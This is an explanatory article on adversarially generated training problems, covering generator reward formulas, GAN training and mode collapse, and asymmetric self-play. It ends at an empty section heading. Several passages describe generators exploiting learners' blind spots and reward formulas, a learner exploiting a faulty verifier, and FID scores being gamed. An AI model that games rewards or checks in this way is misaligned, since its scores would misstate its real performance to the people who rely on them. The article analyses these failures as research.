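# Adversarially generated training problems and how a generator can exploit the learner's blind spots

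## How a problem generator is trained and how it can mislead

Adversarially generated training problems are exercises that one machine-learning model, the generator, produces to train another, the learner. Papers also call the two models the proposer and solver, or the teacher and student. The process is adversarial because the generator is rewarded for finding tasks the learner cannot yet do. Researchers have trained maze-navigating agents, code-writing models and theorem provers in this way.

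A problem generator is useful because it can supply problems that get harder as the learner improves, without anyone having to write them. But a learner can fail at a problem for many reasons, and only some of them make the problem worth practising. The problem may have no solution, it may have two defensible answers of which the marking scheme accepts only one, or it may be a sound problem of a kind that never comes up outside training.

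### The training loop

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is then updated so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer. According to *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a language model working on a reasoning question receives the reward only after it has written its entire answer.

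*CompassPlay* (2026), a paper on training models for code and theorem proving, lays out the loop in about its plainest form:

1. The generator writes a problem, starting from a prompt such as some earlier problems or a known theorem.
2. The learner makes k separate attempts at it.
3. A verifier marks each attempt 1 or 0. For code, the verifier runs a program. For mathematics it can be Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.
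4. The average of the marks is the solve rate, s. Two correct attempts out of eight give s = 0.25.
5. A training step updates both models. The learner's reward is its marks, and the generator's reward is some function of s.

The loop then repeats with a slightly different learner, so the problems change too, and this sequence of problems is the curriculum. One model can be both generator and learner, as in the paper's coding experiments, where the two share a single set of weights.

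The verifier decides only whether an answer is right. No separate step checks whether the problem was worth setting, so that judgment depends entirely on the formula in step 5.

### Why fixed and random problems run out

A fixed set of problems is simpler than a generator, but it works only until the learner has nothing left to learn from it. Many common training algorithms compare each attempt's score with the average score of all attempts at the same question. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the differences are zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. The learner therefore learns from a question only when some of its attempts succeed and others fail, and as it improves, it starts getting more of these questions right every time.

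*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model gains from problems that adjust to its level. The researchers took a small language model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 processor-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 processor-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 on adjusting problems raised it by 3.37. Some of the larger gain may come from novelty, since the adjusting problems were also of new kinds. A cleaner comparison used 256 kinds of problem with either an adjusting or a fixed spread of difficulty, and the adjusting version consistently did better.

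Drawing problems at random from a huge range does not help much. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to sort lists whose difficulty ranged from trivial to far beyond its ability. The model never ran out of problems, but only a small share were at a suitable level. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the useful band as a thin slice that moves during training, with the vast majority of difficulty settings too easy or too hard. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a further problem with mazes. Blocks placed at random rarely line up into walls, so a learner trained on them hardly ever sees a real maze.

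Problems can adjust to the learner without an adversary. Those in *RLVE* came from 400 hand-written programs, each of which raised its difficulty by one level whenever the learner reached 90% accuracy. The argument for training a generator is mainly that it saves people the labour of writing such programs. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, also point to the dwindling stock of good human-written data. Zeng and colleagues tried having language models write the programs, but found it hard to keep the questions unambiguous, the problems valid and varied, and the verifiers robust without human help. We should expect the same faults when a model writes problems for a reward.

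### Four rewards for the generator

When every attempt either passes or fails, the learner has a solve rate s on each problem, and s* is the best solve rate that any learner could reach on it. Four formulas recur in the literature.

- Minimax reward: 1 − s. It rises whenever the learner does worse, whatever the reason.
- Regret: s* − s, the gap between what is achievable and what the learner achieves.
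- Difficulty reward: 1 − s when s lies strictly between 0 and 1, and zero or a penalty when the learner always fails or always succeeds.
- Learnability: s(1 − s). It is zero at both ends and highest, at 0.25, for problems the learner solves half the time.

Minimax, the crudest training objective, rewards the generator when the learner fails. In mazes, as Dennis and colleagues explain, this gives the generator an incentive to wall off the goal completely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes the same drift among language models, towards "unsolvable noise". Rewarding the generator only when the learner succeeds is no better, since it yields trivial problems.

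Dennis and colleagues proposed regret as the fix. A walled-off goal has s* = 0 and therefore zero regret, so the generator gains nothing by building one. In theory, training on regret also limits how badly the learner can do in its worst case. Nobody knows s* in advance, so they trained a second learner and used its score as a stand-in. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, later examined two other common stand-ins in a simulated robot-navigation task. They found that both tracked the success rate more closely than regret, so much of the training used layouts the learner had already mastered.

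The difficulty reward avoids this problem without a second learner. Faro and colleagues estimate s* from the learner's own attempts, as 1 if any of them succeeded and 0 if none did. On pass-or-fail problems, their regret is then 1 − s for anything the learner sometimes solves and zero otherwise, which is exactly the difficulty reward. But a solvable problem that this particular learner never solves now scores the same as an impossible one. A blind spot is a kind of problem that can be solved but on which the learner fails. The difficulty reward can find partial blind spots, where the learner sometimes succeeds, but not total ones, where it never does. With only eight attempts, even a problem that the learner solves 5% of the time will look impossible about two times in three.

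Learnability has the most theory behind it. Rutherford and colleagues interpret s as the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − s as the room left for improvement, so their product is an expected improvement. Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derived a slightly more general version, s(s* − s), from simple models of a learner; it reduces to s(1 − s) when the problem is fully solvable. Foster and colleagues proved that, for several standard algorithms and under some assumptions, the expected improvement from one training step cannot exceed a quantity proportional to learnability.

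That is only an upper limit, though, and a problem can fall well below it. In their experiments, picking questions by learnability raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 22.8% to 24.9% with one algorithm, and matched the ordinary method's best result in about a third of the steps, but highly learnable questions did not always help. The questions also came from existing datasets, so no generator had shaped them to score well on the formula.

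A generator can exploit a reward that leaves out s*. Suppose a coin toss decides the answer to a problem. The learner is right half the time and can never do better, so s and s* are both 0.5. Regret and s(s* − s) are both zero, but plain learnability is 0.25, its maximum, and stays there however long the learner practises. The difficulty reward is 0.5. A question with two reasonable readings, only one of which the verifier accepts, can behave similarly.

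### A worked example

Say the learner is to help programmers, and its exercises ask what a given program will print. The generator can write four kinds. Some programs print a long random number, which is impossible to predict. Some are contrived: they push a piece of text through fifteen pointless reversals and substitutions, with a definite answer at the end, and nobody would ever write one at work. Some are useful, ordinary functions with a loop and an awkward special case. The rest add two small numbers, which the learner has mastered. With made-up solve rates, the rewards look like this:

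| Kind of problem | Solve rate s | Minimax | Regret | Difficulty | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrived | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Useful | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under minimax, the generator scores highest by writing impossible programs. Regret and the difficulty reward prevent this, but they give contrived programs the highest score, 0.8 compared with 0.6 for useful ones. Only learnability scores useful programs higher than contrived ones, at 0.24 compared with 0.16.

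As the learner practises useful programs, its solve rate on them climbs. At a solve rate of 0.8, the two kinds of program earn the same reward, 0.16. At 0.9, the useful programs earn only 0.09, while the contrived ones, which the learner has hardly practised, still earn 0.16. From then on, the generator earns more by writing text-scrambling puzzles, even though the learner still gets one useful program in ten wrong. Practice on the puzzles initially raises their reward, because their learnability increases until the learner solves half of them.

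The four formulas contain no error, but they leave out the target distribution, meaning the problems people want the learner to do well on and how often each comes up. All four depend on s, and regret also depends on s*. These numbers describe how well a learner does on a problem. Two problems with the same solve rate get the same difficulty reward even if, as *CompassPlay* points out, they exercise quite different skills.

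How much that omission matters depends on the target. *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) compared a learnability-type rule with a version that also multiplies in each task's similarity to a target task and the learner's remaining potential on that target. One test used a grid world with six kinds of task. The goal was to master a single kind (clear an obstacle, unlock a door, pick up an object), but three-quarters of the training tasks came from three of the other kinds. The version with the target terms beat every rival by a large margin. In a walking task where all the terrain counted equally, the two versions tied for first place. In a third test, steering a point through narrow gates, the plain rule still reached the target tasks by moving on to harder ones, although it finished behind the version with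 the target terms. So a generator can sometimes ignore the target and still succeed, if harder tasks happen to be closer to the target. However, these experiments chose tasks from within set bounds, and a model that writes its own problems can drift much further from the target.

### Five questions to ask of a generated problem

A generator can fail in two ways. It can produce degenerate problems, such as the random-number programs above, which earn it reward but teach the learner little because they are impossible, ambiguous, padded or copied. It can also produce unrepresentative problems, such as the text-scrambling programs, which are valid and solvable and may teach the learner a good deal, but which come up much less often in use than in training, or not at all.

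Degenerate and unrepresentative problems also need different remedies. A gate, a filter on which problems enter training, can reject many degenerate problems one at a time. An unrepresentative problem provides much less evidence for rejecting it, since it may look fine by itself. Unrepresentative problems call for an anchor, meaning real examples or target problems that keep the generator near the target distribution.

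Five questions cover the ground.

1. Can the problem be solved? Regret and the difficulty reward each build in a test of this, and minimax does not.

2. Is its answer well defined? A verifier that accepts wrong answers, or rejects right ones, does its damage twice. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on code generation, warns that a learner can exploit such a verifier, which corrupts its own training and also any curriculum that depends on its performance.

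3. Does it teach anything? A solve rate between 0 and 1 is a start, but Yang and colleagues note that learnability does not measure novelty or variety. In one of the *CompassPlay* experiments the generator saw a theorem and earned its reward for problems that would push the learner's training in the same direction as that theorem's proof. It took to handing back the same theorem with the names changed. Yu and colleagues add that generators can slide back towards material the learner has mastered, and that standard tests do not show the decline at once.

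4. Is it of a kind that matters? Nothing inside the loop can settle this, and a generator brings habits of its own before any reward acts on it. Yu and colleagues had several language models write 1,000 queries each without examples. On a scale that estimates the number of distinct kinds of query in a set, the most varied model they highlight scored 12. Prompts that drew on a whole set of human-written examples raised the figure to 29.1.

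5. Does it appear at the right frequency? Imagine a learner that reviews code and has to say whether it contains a fault. Programs with subtle faults stump the learner more often than clean ones, so the generator writes mostly faulty programs. Every one of them is solvable, clear, instructive and relevant. But if nine training programs in ten contain a fault and one in fifty does at work, the learner may well come out of training reporting faults that aren't there.

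## Generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, were the first widely used systems in which one model's output served as another model's training problems. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator to turn random numbers into images, and a classifier to tell those images from real ones. The classifier, also called the discriminator or the critic, is the learner. Each generated image is a problem in which the classifier must decide whether the image is real or fake. The image's origin determines the correct answer, so nobody has to build a verifier.

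People usually train a GAN for its images and discard the classifier afterwards, so the generator matters more than the learner. The generator gets a minimax reward, the same kind that favoured unsolvable mazes with walled-off goals. In a GAN, however, an unsolvable problem is the aim, because a fake that no classifier could tell from a real image is as good as a real one.

### The objective

The classifier outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that image x is real. The generator turns a random input z into an image G(z). The two models pull a single number in opposite directions:

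V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The classifier's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it. The original experiments alternated one classifier update with one generator update.

For any given generator, the best possible classifier is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) is how common x is among real images and p_g(x) is how common it is among fakes. The proof is short. At each x, the classifier needs the value y that maximises a·log y + b·log(1 − y), with a = p_data(x) and b = p_g(x), and that value is a/(a + b). So an image three times as common among real images as among fakes gets a score of 0.75.

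Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_g), which the generator minimises when the classifier is optimal. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and log 2 when they do not overlap, so the generator's objective ranges from 0 at worst to −log 4, about −1.39, at best. At that minimum, the fakes have the same distribution as the real data, so D* is ½ everywhere and the classifier does no better than chance.

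Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if the classifier becomes optimal in every round and each generator update adjusts the distribution p_g directly. In practice, training adjusts the weights of a neural network rather than p_g itself, and the classifier gets only a step or so between generator updates. The later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the minimax version as mostly of theoretical interest.

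Early in training, the minimax objective V gives the generator little to learn from, because the fakes are so poor that the classifier rejects them with near certainty and small changes to them hardly affect V. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. For a fake that the classifier rates 1% likely to be real, this increases the size of the gradient with respect to the classifier's raw score from 0.01 to 0.99.

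### Mode collapse

Suppose the real images fall into eight equally common kinds, and the generator produces only one of them, flawlessly. That kind makes up an eighth of the real images and all of the fakes, so by the formula above, an optimal classifier would give each fake a score of 1/9. The generator's objective would be about −0.39, far above its minimum of −1.39. GANs still produce too few kinds of image often enough in practice that the failure has a name, mode collapse, where "mode" means one of the kinds.

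Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, trace mode collapse to the generator's update, which treats the classifier as fixed. Against a fixed classifier, the best output is the single image with the highest score, so each update moves the generator closer to producing only that image. The classifier then trains on these fakes and lowers their scores. Another kind of image now scores highest, so the generator shifts to that. The classifier then learns to score the new fakes lower, and because they no longer include the first kind, its scores for that kind can rise again. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that the generator could collapse if it trained too much between classifier updates, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

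Metz and colleagues reproduced the chase with eight clusters of points arranged in a ring. The output of a standard GAN rotated from cluster to cluster and never put much weight on more than one at a time. To fix this, before each generator update they computed how the classifier would respond over its next few steps, and included that response in the generator's gradient. Concentrating on one cluster then raised the generator's loss immediately. With ten steps of look-ahead, the generator's output quickly spread over the whole ring.

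Lost modes are hard to count in photographs, so researchers use artificial images made of three handwritten digits. There are 1,000 possible combinations, and a separate digit-reading network can count how many a generator produces. In tests by Metz and colleagues, a standard GAN produced about 31 combinations on average when its classifier was a quarter of the generator's size, and 628 when it was half the generator's size. Ten steps of look-ahead raised these figures to 327 and 817. Doubling the classifier's size therefore increased the count more than look-ahead did.

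Mode collapse is easy to miss by eye because each fake may be good on its own, with the only fault being how often each kind appears. Metz and colleagues note that dropping the rarer kinds can even make a GAN's samples look better, since the generator can then use all its capacity for typical images.

### Why the two models can circle without settling

The generator and classifier may never settle, even when the generator has only one point to produce. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) showed this in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* with a GAN that has two adjustable numbers, t and w. All the real data sit at the point 0, and the generator always outputs the point t. The classifier gives any point x the score w·x, where w is the slope and a high score means "fake".

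In the simplest version, the payoff is the fake's score minus the real data's score, which comes to w·t. The classifier raises the payoff and the generator lowers it, and the only balance point is t = 0, w = 0. If both models update at the same moment with step size h, then

new t = t − h·w

new w = w + h·t

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

(new t)² + (new w)² = (1 + h²)(t² + w²)

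Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the balance point by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a percent per step and about 1.64-fold over 100 steps.

In one run, the generator starts at t = 1 and the classifier starts flat, with w = 0. The slope grows because the fake is on the positive side, and the growing slope pushes the generator towards the data. After 16 steps the generator is almost at the data, at t = −0.03, but w has climbed to 1.08, so the next updates keep pushing it in the same direction, away from the data. The generator starts to return only after the slope has fallen to zero and turned negative. One full circuit takes about 63 steps, and each circuit is wider than the last.

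Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the two models circle the balance point. Mescheder and colleagues found that the models also loop around it without approaching it when they take turns, as they do in most real training. With the loss function from 2014, the models still spiral outward, but more slowly. Near the balance point, their distance from it grows about 1.13-fold in 100 simultaneous steps.

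Nothing pushes w to zero once the generator has reached the data. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen in models much larger than this two-number example, whenever real data fill only a thin slice of the space of possible data, as natural images probably do.

### Gradient penalties, and the R3GAN recipe

A gradient penalty supplies the missing push by penalizing the classifier for how sharply its score changes when the image changes slightly. In the two-number example, it adds a term that shrinks w at every step. With a penalty of strength 1 and h = 0.1, the distance from the balance point falls to about 1% of its starting value in 100 steps; without the penalty, it grew by 64%. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a penalty on real images alone, or on fakes alone, also makes more general GANs converge if training starts close enough to the balance point.

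That proviso mattered when Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tried the penalty on real images alone in the 1,000-combination digit test, and training diverged early. At the start of training the generator is far from the balance point, and a penalty on real images does little to restrain the classifier's slope around the fakes. Penalising both kinds of image stabilised training but did not cure mode collapse, as the standard loss with both penalties covered only 693 of the 1,000 combinations.

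The rest came from a paired loss that Huang and colleagues took from earlier work. A standard classifier scores each image separately, so it may end up with a single boundary between real and fake, and the generator can succeed by moving all its output just past one point on that boundary. The paired loss scores each fake relative to a real image. In effect, this keeps a boundary near every real image, so a generator that ignores some of them incurs a higher loss. With pairing and both penalties, coverage rose from 693 to all 1,000.

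Huang and colleagues built this loss into a simple image model, R3GAN, and dropped nearly all the tricks earlier GANs relied on. They list DCGAN, an influential design from 2015, at 99 combinations and StyleGAN2, long the standard model, at 940. On photographs of faces, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, as represented by an image-recognition network, and lower is better. They tested R3GAN only on fairly small images, and its output was about as varied as that of diffusion models (which build an image by removing noise in many steps) or slightly less so.

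A generator can exploit FID as well. Some GANs start their classifier from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the network used to compute FID was trained on the same collection. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this improves the score without making the images look better to people.

### Judging batches and keeping old fakes

Another remedy for collapse is minibatch discrimination, which shows the classifier several images together. The classifier can then notice that a generator is making nearly identical pictures of a cat, which it couldn't tell from one good picture. *Generative AI in Depth* (2025), a survey, credits the technique with steadier training as well as less collapse. *PacGAN* (2017) used a particularly simple form, in which the classifier judges a small pack of images as a whole. Its generator produced all 1,000 digit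 combinations in every trial, and the change added only about 0.3% to the classifier's size.

Results elsewhere are less impressive. The StyleGAN models used a lighter version, which gives the classifier a single measure of how much the images in a batch vary. Huang and colleagues report that it raised coverage only from 857 to 881 in an earlier model, and R3GAN does not use it.

Training the classifier on old fakes as well as new ones helps keep the generator and classifier from repeating the same cycle. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained a generator to make computer-drawn eyes look like photographs. Each drawing had a known gaze direction, so the pictures could be used to train a model that estimates where a person is looking. A classifier that saw only the latest fakes forgot what was wrong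 with earlier ones, so old flaws could come back. To prevent this, the researchers stored past fakes and drew half the fakes in each classifier batch from the store.

Here the generated images were used to train a third model, which estimated gaze, so the harm from bad ones is easy to measure. The gaze model's average error on real photographs was 7.8 degrees when the generator had been trained with the store of old fakes, and 12.2 degrees when it had been trained without it. Training on the unaltered drawings gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so adversarial training without the store made the drawings worse training material.

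### Faults that the classifier barely sees

An October 2026 experiment in *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) comes closest to showing a generator settling into a learner's blind spot. The experiment used a GAN loss alone to train a one-step version of SDXL, an image model that normally needs many steps. A frozen vision network turns each image into features, which are randomly mixed before they reach the classifier. Some features come through the mixing strongly and others faintly, and the faint ones barely affect the classifier's score. The generator therefore gets little pressure to correct any faults that show up in them.

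When the researchers kept the mixing fixed, image quality improved quickly and then slowly deteriorated. They tested for a blind spot by fitting simple new classifiers to the mixed features. From 2,500 steps onwards, these classifiers were worse at telling fakes from real images with the mixing used in training than with a freshly drawn one. Most of the images' remaining flaws seem to have been ones that the classifier used in training could hardly detect.

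Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps cut the FID from 14.54 to 12.08, while two standard treatments for an overfitted classifier lowered it only to 14.46 and 14.38. Adding an improved gradient penalty brought the one-step model's FID down to 11.03, compared with 19.29 for the original multi-step SDXL on the same test. Redrawing the mixing moves the learner's weak points before the generator's faults can gather there, without changing the generator's reward.

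### Where GANs stand

Gradient penalties have held up better than the other remedies, but they don't make large GANs stable by themselves. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) applied R3GAN's loss to transformers, the type of network used in language models, and found that larger models often diverged unless the learning rate was lowered in proportion to the network's width. With that and other adjustments, they reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that training diverged with an unmodified transformer. Their explanation is that the GAN objective specifies which images the generator should produce but not which random input should produce which image, so the generator keeps drifting between equally good ways of matching inputs to images. They added a penalty on the distance between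 each input and its output, which favours one matching, and reached an FID of 2.38, or 1.94 with a much deeper network.

One-step methods from outside the GAN family have since done better on the same benchmark. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29, and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) reports a lower figure. Much adversarial training is now the final stage of another process. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes a series of systems that use it to sharpen diffusion models or to let them generate images and video in fewer steps.

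Collapse also still occurs. In one run in *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a model trained with the GAN loss alone produced the same image for different prompts, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls collapse "the central concern with adversarial training". *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting the R3GAN recipe to fill gaps in time series.

### Real data in every update

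Despite these difficulties, a GAN has a safeguard that most later systems lack. In the algorithm of Goodfellow and colleagues, every classifier update uses as many real images as fakes, so half of the learner's training examples come from the target distribution, whatever the generator does. The code-review example had no such limit on the generator's share of the training data.

The real images also constrain the generator. The optimal score, p_data/(p_data + p_g), depends on the target distribution, p_data, so an image that never occurs in the real data scores zero, however novel it is. The solve-rate formulas have no term for a target distribution.

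Comparing a generator's output with real examples is much better at preventing strange output than narrow output. A collapsed generator's images can all look real yet vary little, and language models that write problems lose variety in a similar way. Some later systems bring real examples back into training, including one that trains a model to repair bugs. In most of them, though, the learner practises only on problems the generator writes, and the reward doesn't use any real problems.

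## Asymmetric self-play, in which a task is set by doing it first

A generator that must carry out each task before setting it cannot easily set an impossible one. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) built a training scheme on this idea in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*. The generator, Alice, and the learner, Bob, take turns controlling the same agent, such as a figure in a maze or a simulated car. Alice acts for a while, then stops. Bob must then either undo what Alice did, returning everything to its starting state, or repeat it, starting from the same state as Alice and reaching the one where she stopped. Each task is a state to reach, so it needs no description in words, and the verifier only has to compare two states.

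The researchers wanted to prepare Bob for a separate target task with rare rewards, so they mixed self-play with attempts at that task, which Bob made alone.

### The two rewards

Let t_A be the number of steps Alice takes before stopping and t_B the number Bob takes to finish. The rewards are

R_B = −γ·t_B

R_A = γ·max(0, t_B − t_A)

where γ is a constant that keeps these rewards on the same scale as those of the target task. An episode has a limit of t_Max steps for the two together. If Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as t_Max − t_A.

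With a limit of 80 steps and γ set to 1, some made-up tasks would pay as follows:

| Task | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, and Bob is quick | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Long, and Bob nearly keeps pace | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Short, but Bob is slow | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| Short, and Bob fails | 5 | 75 | 70 |
| Long, and Bob fails | 30 | 50 | 20 |

When Bob fails, Alice earns t_Max − 2t_A, so each extra step Alice takes lowers that reward by two points. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do, which is likely to be just beyond Bob's ability. Once Bob masters it, Alice earns nothing from it and has to find another.

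In the repeat version, this reward is a cautious estimate of Bob's regret, which is his time minus the shortest possible time. Alice cannot beat the shortest time, so t_B − t_A never overstates Bob's regret, but it understates it when Alice takes a roundabout route.

### When a demonstration proves that a task is solvable

The proof depends on the environment. For Bob to repeat a task, the researchers must be able to reset the environment to Alice's starting state, and the same actions must have the same effects. For Bob to undo a task, the actions must be reversible, or nearly so. Alice could easily push a glass off a table, for example, but Bob could not undo that. Bob may also have too few steps left to repeat a task if Alice uses more than half the steps in an episode, but she then earns nothing.

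Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, under ideal conditions, this game teaches Bob to get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. They assume a finite number of states, predictable transitions, starting points that cover every state, and a separate table entry for each of Bob's decisions. Suppose that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Alice must then be earning zero, because a positive reward would mean that Bob is slower than Alice on some task and could improve. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never sets, Alice could earn a positive reward by setting it by the fastest route. That would contradict the assumption that Alice cannot do better, so Bob must complete every task in the fewest possible steps.

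### The first experiments

In the simplest experiment, Alice and Bob moved along a hallway with 25 positions. An Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but then held Bob back, because it never set a task that required a long journey. A trained Alice set easy tasks first and harder ones later, and Bob learned about as fast as an agent that received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar positions.

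The second experiment used a maze with a light switch, a key switch that opened a door, and a flag on the far side of the door. To reach the flag, Bob had to turn on the light and open the door. One episode in five was self-play. Alice's early tasks involved no objects, and later ones involved one, then two, then three. An Alice that acted at random never used more than one. Bob learned to reach the flag much sooner with self-play than by practising on the flag task alone.

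Results on harder tasks were good but mixed. On a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, self-play performed about as well as two leading exploration methods. A simulated swimming worm that had to collect apples and avoid bombs earned rewards earlier with self-play than with those two methods, but ended up at about the same level as one of them. In the strategy game StarCraft, where the goal was to train as many soldiers as possible in 200 steps, agents trained with self-play learned faster and performed better in the end than agents given a bonus for novelty.

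Except in the hallway experiment, these comparisons count only attempts at the target task, not self-play episodes. That makes sense where rewards are the scarce resource, but it hides how much computation self-play uses.

### OpenAI's robot arm

Sukhbaatar and colleagues used self-play to supplement Bob's training, whereas Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) trained Bob entirely through self-play in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*. The OpenAI team simulated a robot arm at a table covered with objects. Alice moved the objects, and Bob had to reproduce their final arrangement from the same starting point. Each episode contained up to five such goals.

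Alice received 5 points if Bob failed and 1 point for any valid goal. A goal was invalid if no object had moved or if something had fallen off the table. Alice also lost 3 points for leaving an object beyond the reach of the arm or the view of its camera. The penalty did not rule out such goals, because one that Bob failed still earned 3 points, compared with 1 for a valid goal that Bob solved. The reward no longer depended on Alice's time, and a comparison with a time-based reward found very similar performance.

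The researchers tested Bob on four block tasks that it had never trained on: pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking. Bob learned all four. They also trained other agents directly on a mixture of these tasks. An agent trained without a curriculum made no progress. One trained with a hand-made curriculum that gradually moved goals further away learned only to push and flip a single block. Another, whose curriculum gradually added lifting and stacking, learned nothing, and an agent trained with both curricula combined still could not lift or stack.

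A larger version trained with up to ten objects of varied shapes and then attempted tasks with unfamiliar objects, such as setting a table or standing dominoes in a curve. It did reasonably well on many of these tasks but had trouble with rolling balls, curved pieces and stacks of more than three blocks.

Whenever Bob failed to reach a goal, the researchers also trained Bob to imitate the actions Alice had taken to reach it, a technique they named Alice Behavioral Cloning. The imitation term had half the weight of the ordinary reinforcement-learning term. To keep imitation from changing Bob too abruptly, they removed the incentive to raise the probability of a demonstrated action once that probability had grown by 20% in a round of updates.

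They then removed one component at a time:

- Without imitation, Bob failed every test task.
- When Bob also imitated Alice on goals that Bob had already solved, learning to flip blocks became noticeably unstable.
- Without the limit on abrupt changes, Bob learned to lift and stack slightly more slowly, with some instability.
- With one goal per episode instead of five, learning was much slower and less stable.

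The first result is the most informative because Alice had reached every goal in that run too. Solvable problems were not enough, because Bob also needed successes to learn from. Alice's demonstration shows that the goal is possible and gives Bob a way to reach it.

### Solvable but irrelevant

A demonstration doesn't show that a task is worth learning. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested this in their maze by changing how often the light was off at the start of self-play. In the target task it was always off, so Bob had to learn to switch it on. When the light was initially off in only 30% of self-play episodes, the repeat version did poorly because Bob seldom had to switch it on. The undo version did well because Alice tended to switch the light off and Bob had to switch it back on. Across a range of settings, self-play sped up learning greatly when its tasks resembled the target task, and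 helped less as the tasks became less similar to it.

People can narrow the choice of tasks by defining what counts as Bob matching Alice. *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) counted only a simulated four-legged robot's position on the ground and ignored its height and joint angles. The paper lists the need for this kind of domain knowledge as a limitation. Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, penalised Alice for goals outside a 35-centimetre cube on the table. They kept Bob's learned movement skills, trained a new controller to combine them for each target task, and transferred the results to a real arm.

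Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, measured the value of relevance more directly. Their generator controlled some of the cars in simulated traffic and tried to make the learner's cars crash. Its reward had a solvability term, which required it to show that it could drive every car through the same scene without a collision, and a realism term, which kept the traffic close to recorded human driving. They tested the learner on recorded motorway scenes and on more than 100 hand-designed dangerous ones. The collision rates were:

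| Terms in the generator's reward | Ordinary motorway | Dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.48% | 16.37% |
| Solvability only | 2.33% | 18.62% |
| Realism only | 1.75% | 2.14% |
| Both | 0.00% | 8.78% |

Solvability alone hardly helped, because without realism the scenes became so extreme that practice on them did not carry over to the dangerous test scenes. Realism alone gave the fewest crashes in those test scenes, but the learner became overcautious and swerved violently in ordinary traffic. With both terms, the learner avoided every collision on the ordinary motorway. The demonstration was useful here only in combination with the realism term, which kept the scenes from becoming too extreme.

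### Luck and unfair advantages

Reaching a state once does not prove that anyone can reach it reliably. Suppose Alice rolls three dice and Bob must reproduce the result. Any roll completes Alice's task, but Bob has a 1 in 216 chance of matching it. If Alice is rewarded when Bob fails, she could earn nearly the maximum reward indefinitely. The condition that the same actions have the same effects rules out this case, but many real environments do not meet it.

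Plappert and colleagues worried about a milder form of luck, in which Alice reaches an arrangement "merely by accident" and by a clumsy route. They therefore had Bob imitate Alice only on goals that Bob had failed. This protects Bob from unlearning a better method of its own, but Bob still imitates clumsy demonstrations of the goals it failed.

In the driving system, the generator controlled every car during its demonstration, so it could make the hostile cars behave gently towards its own car and aggressively towards the learner's. It would then be solving an easier problem than the one the learner faced. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues replayed the hostile cars' movements so that both drivers met the same traffic. They also split the generator into two parts, one to attack and one to demonstrate. With neither safeguard, the learner again became overcautious, with a collision rate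 of 1.3% in dangerous scenes but 0.29% on the ordinary motorway, where the full system had no collisions.

### Tasks that Alice never finds

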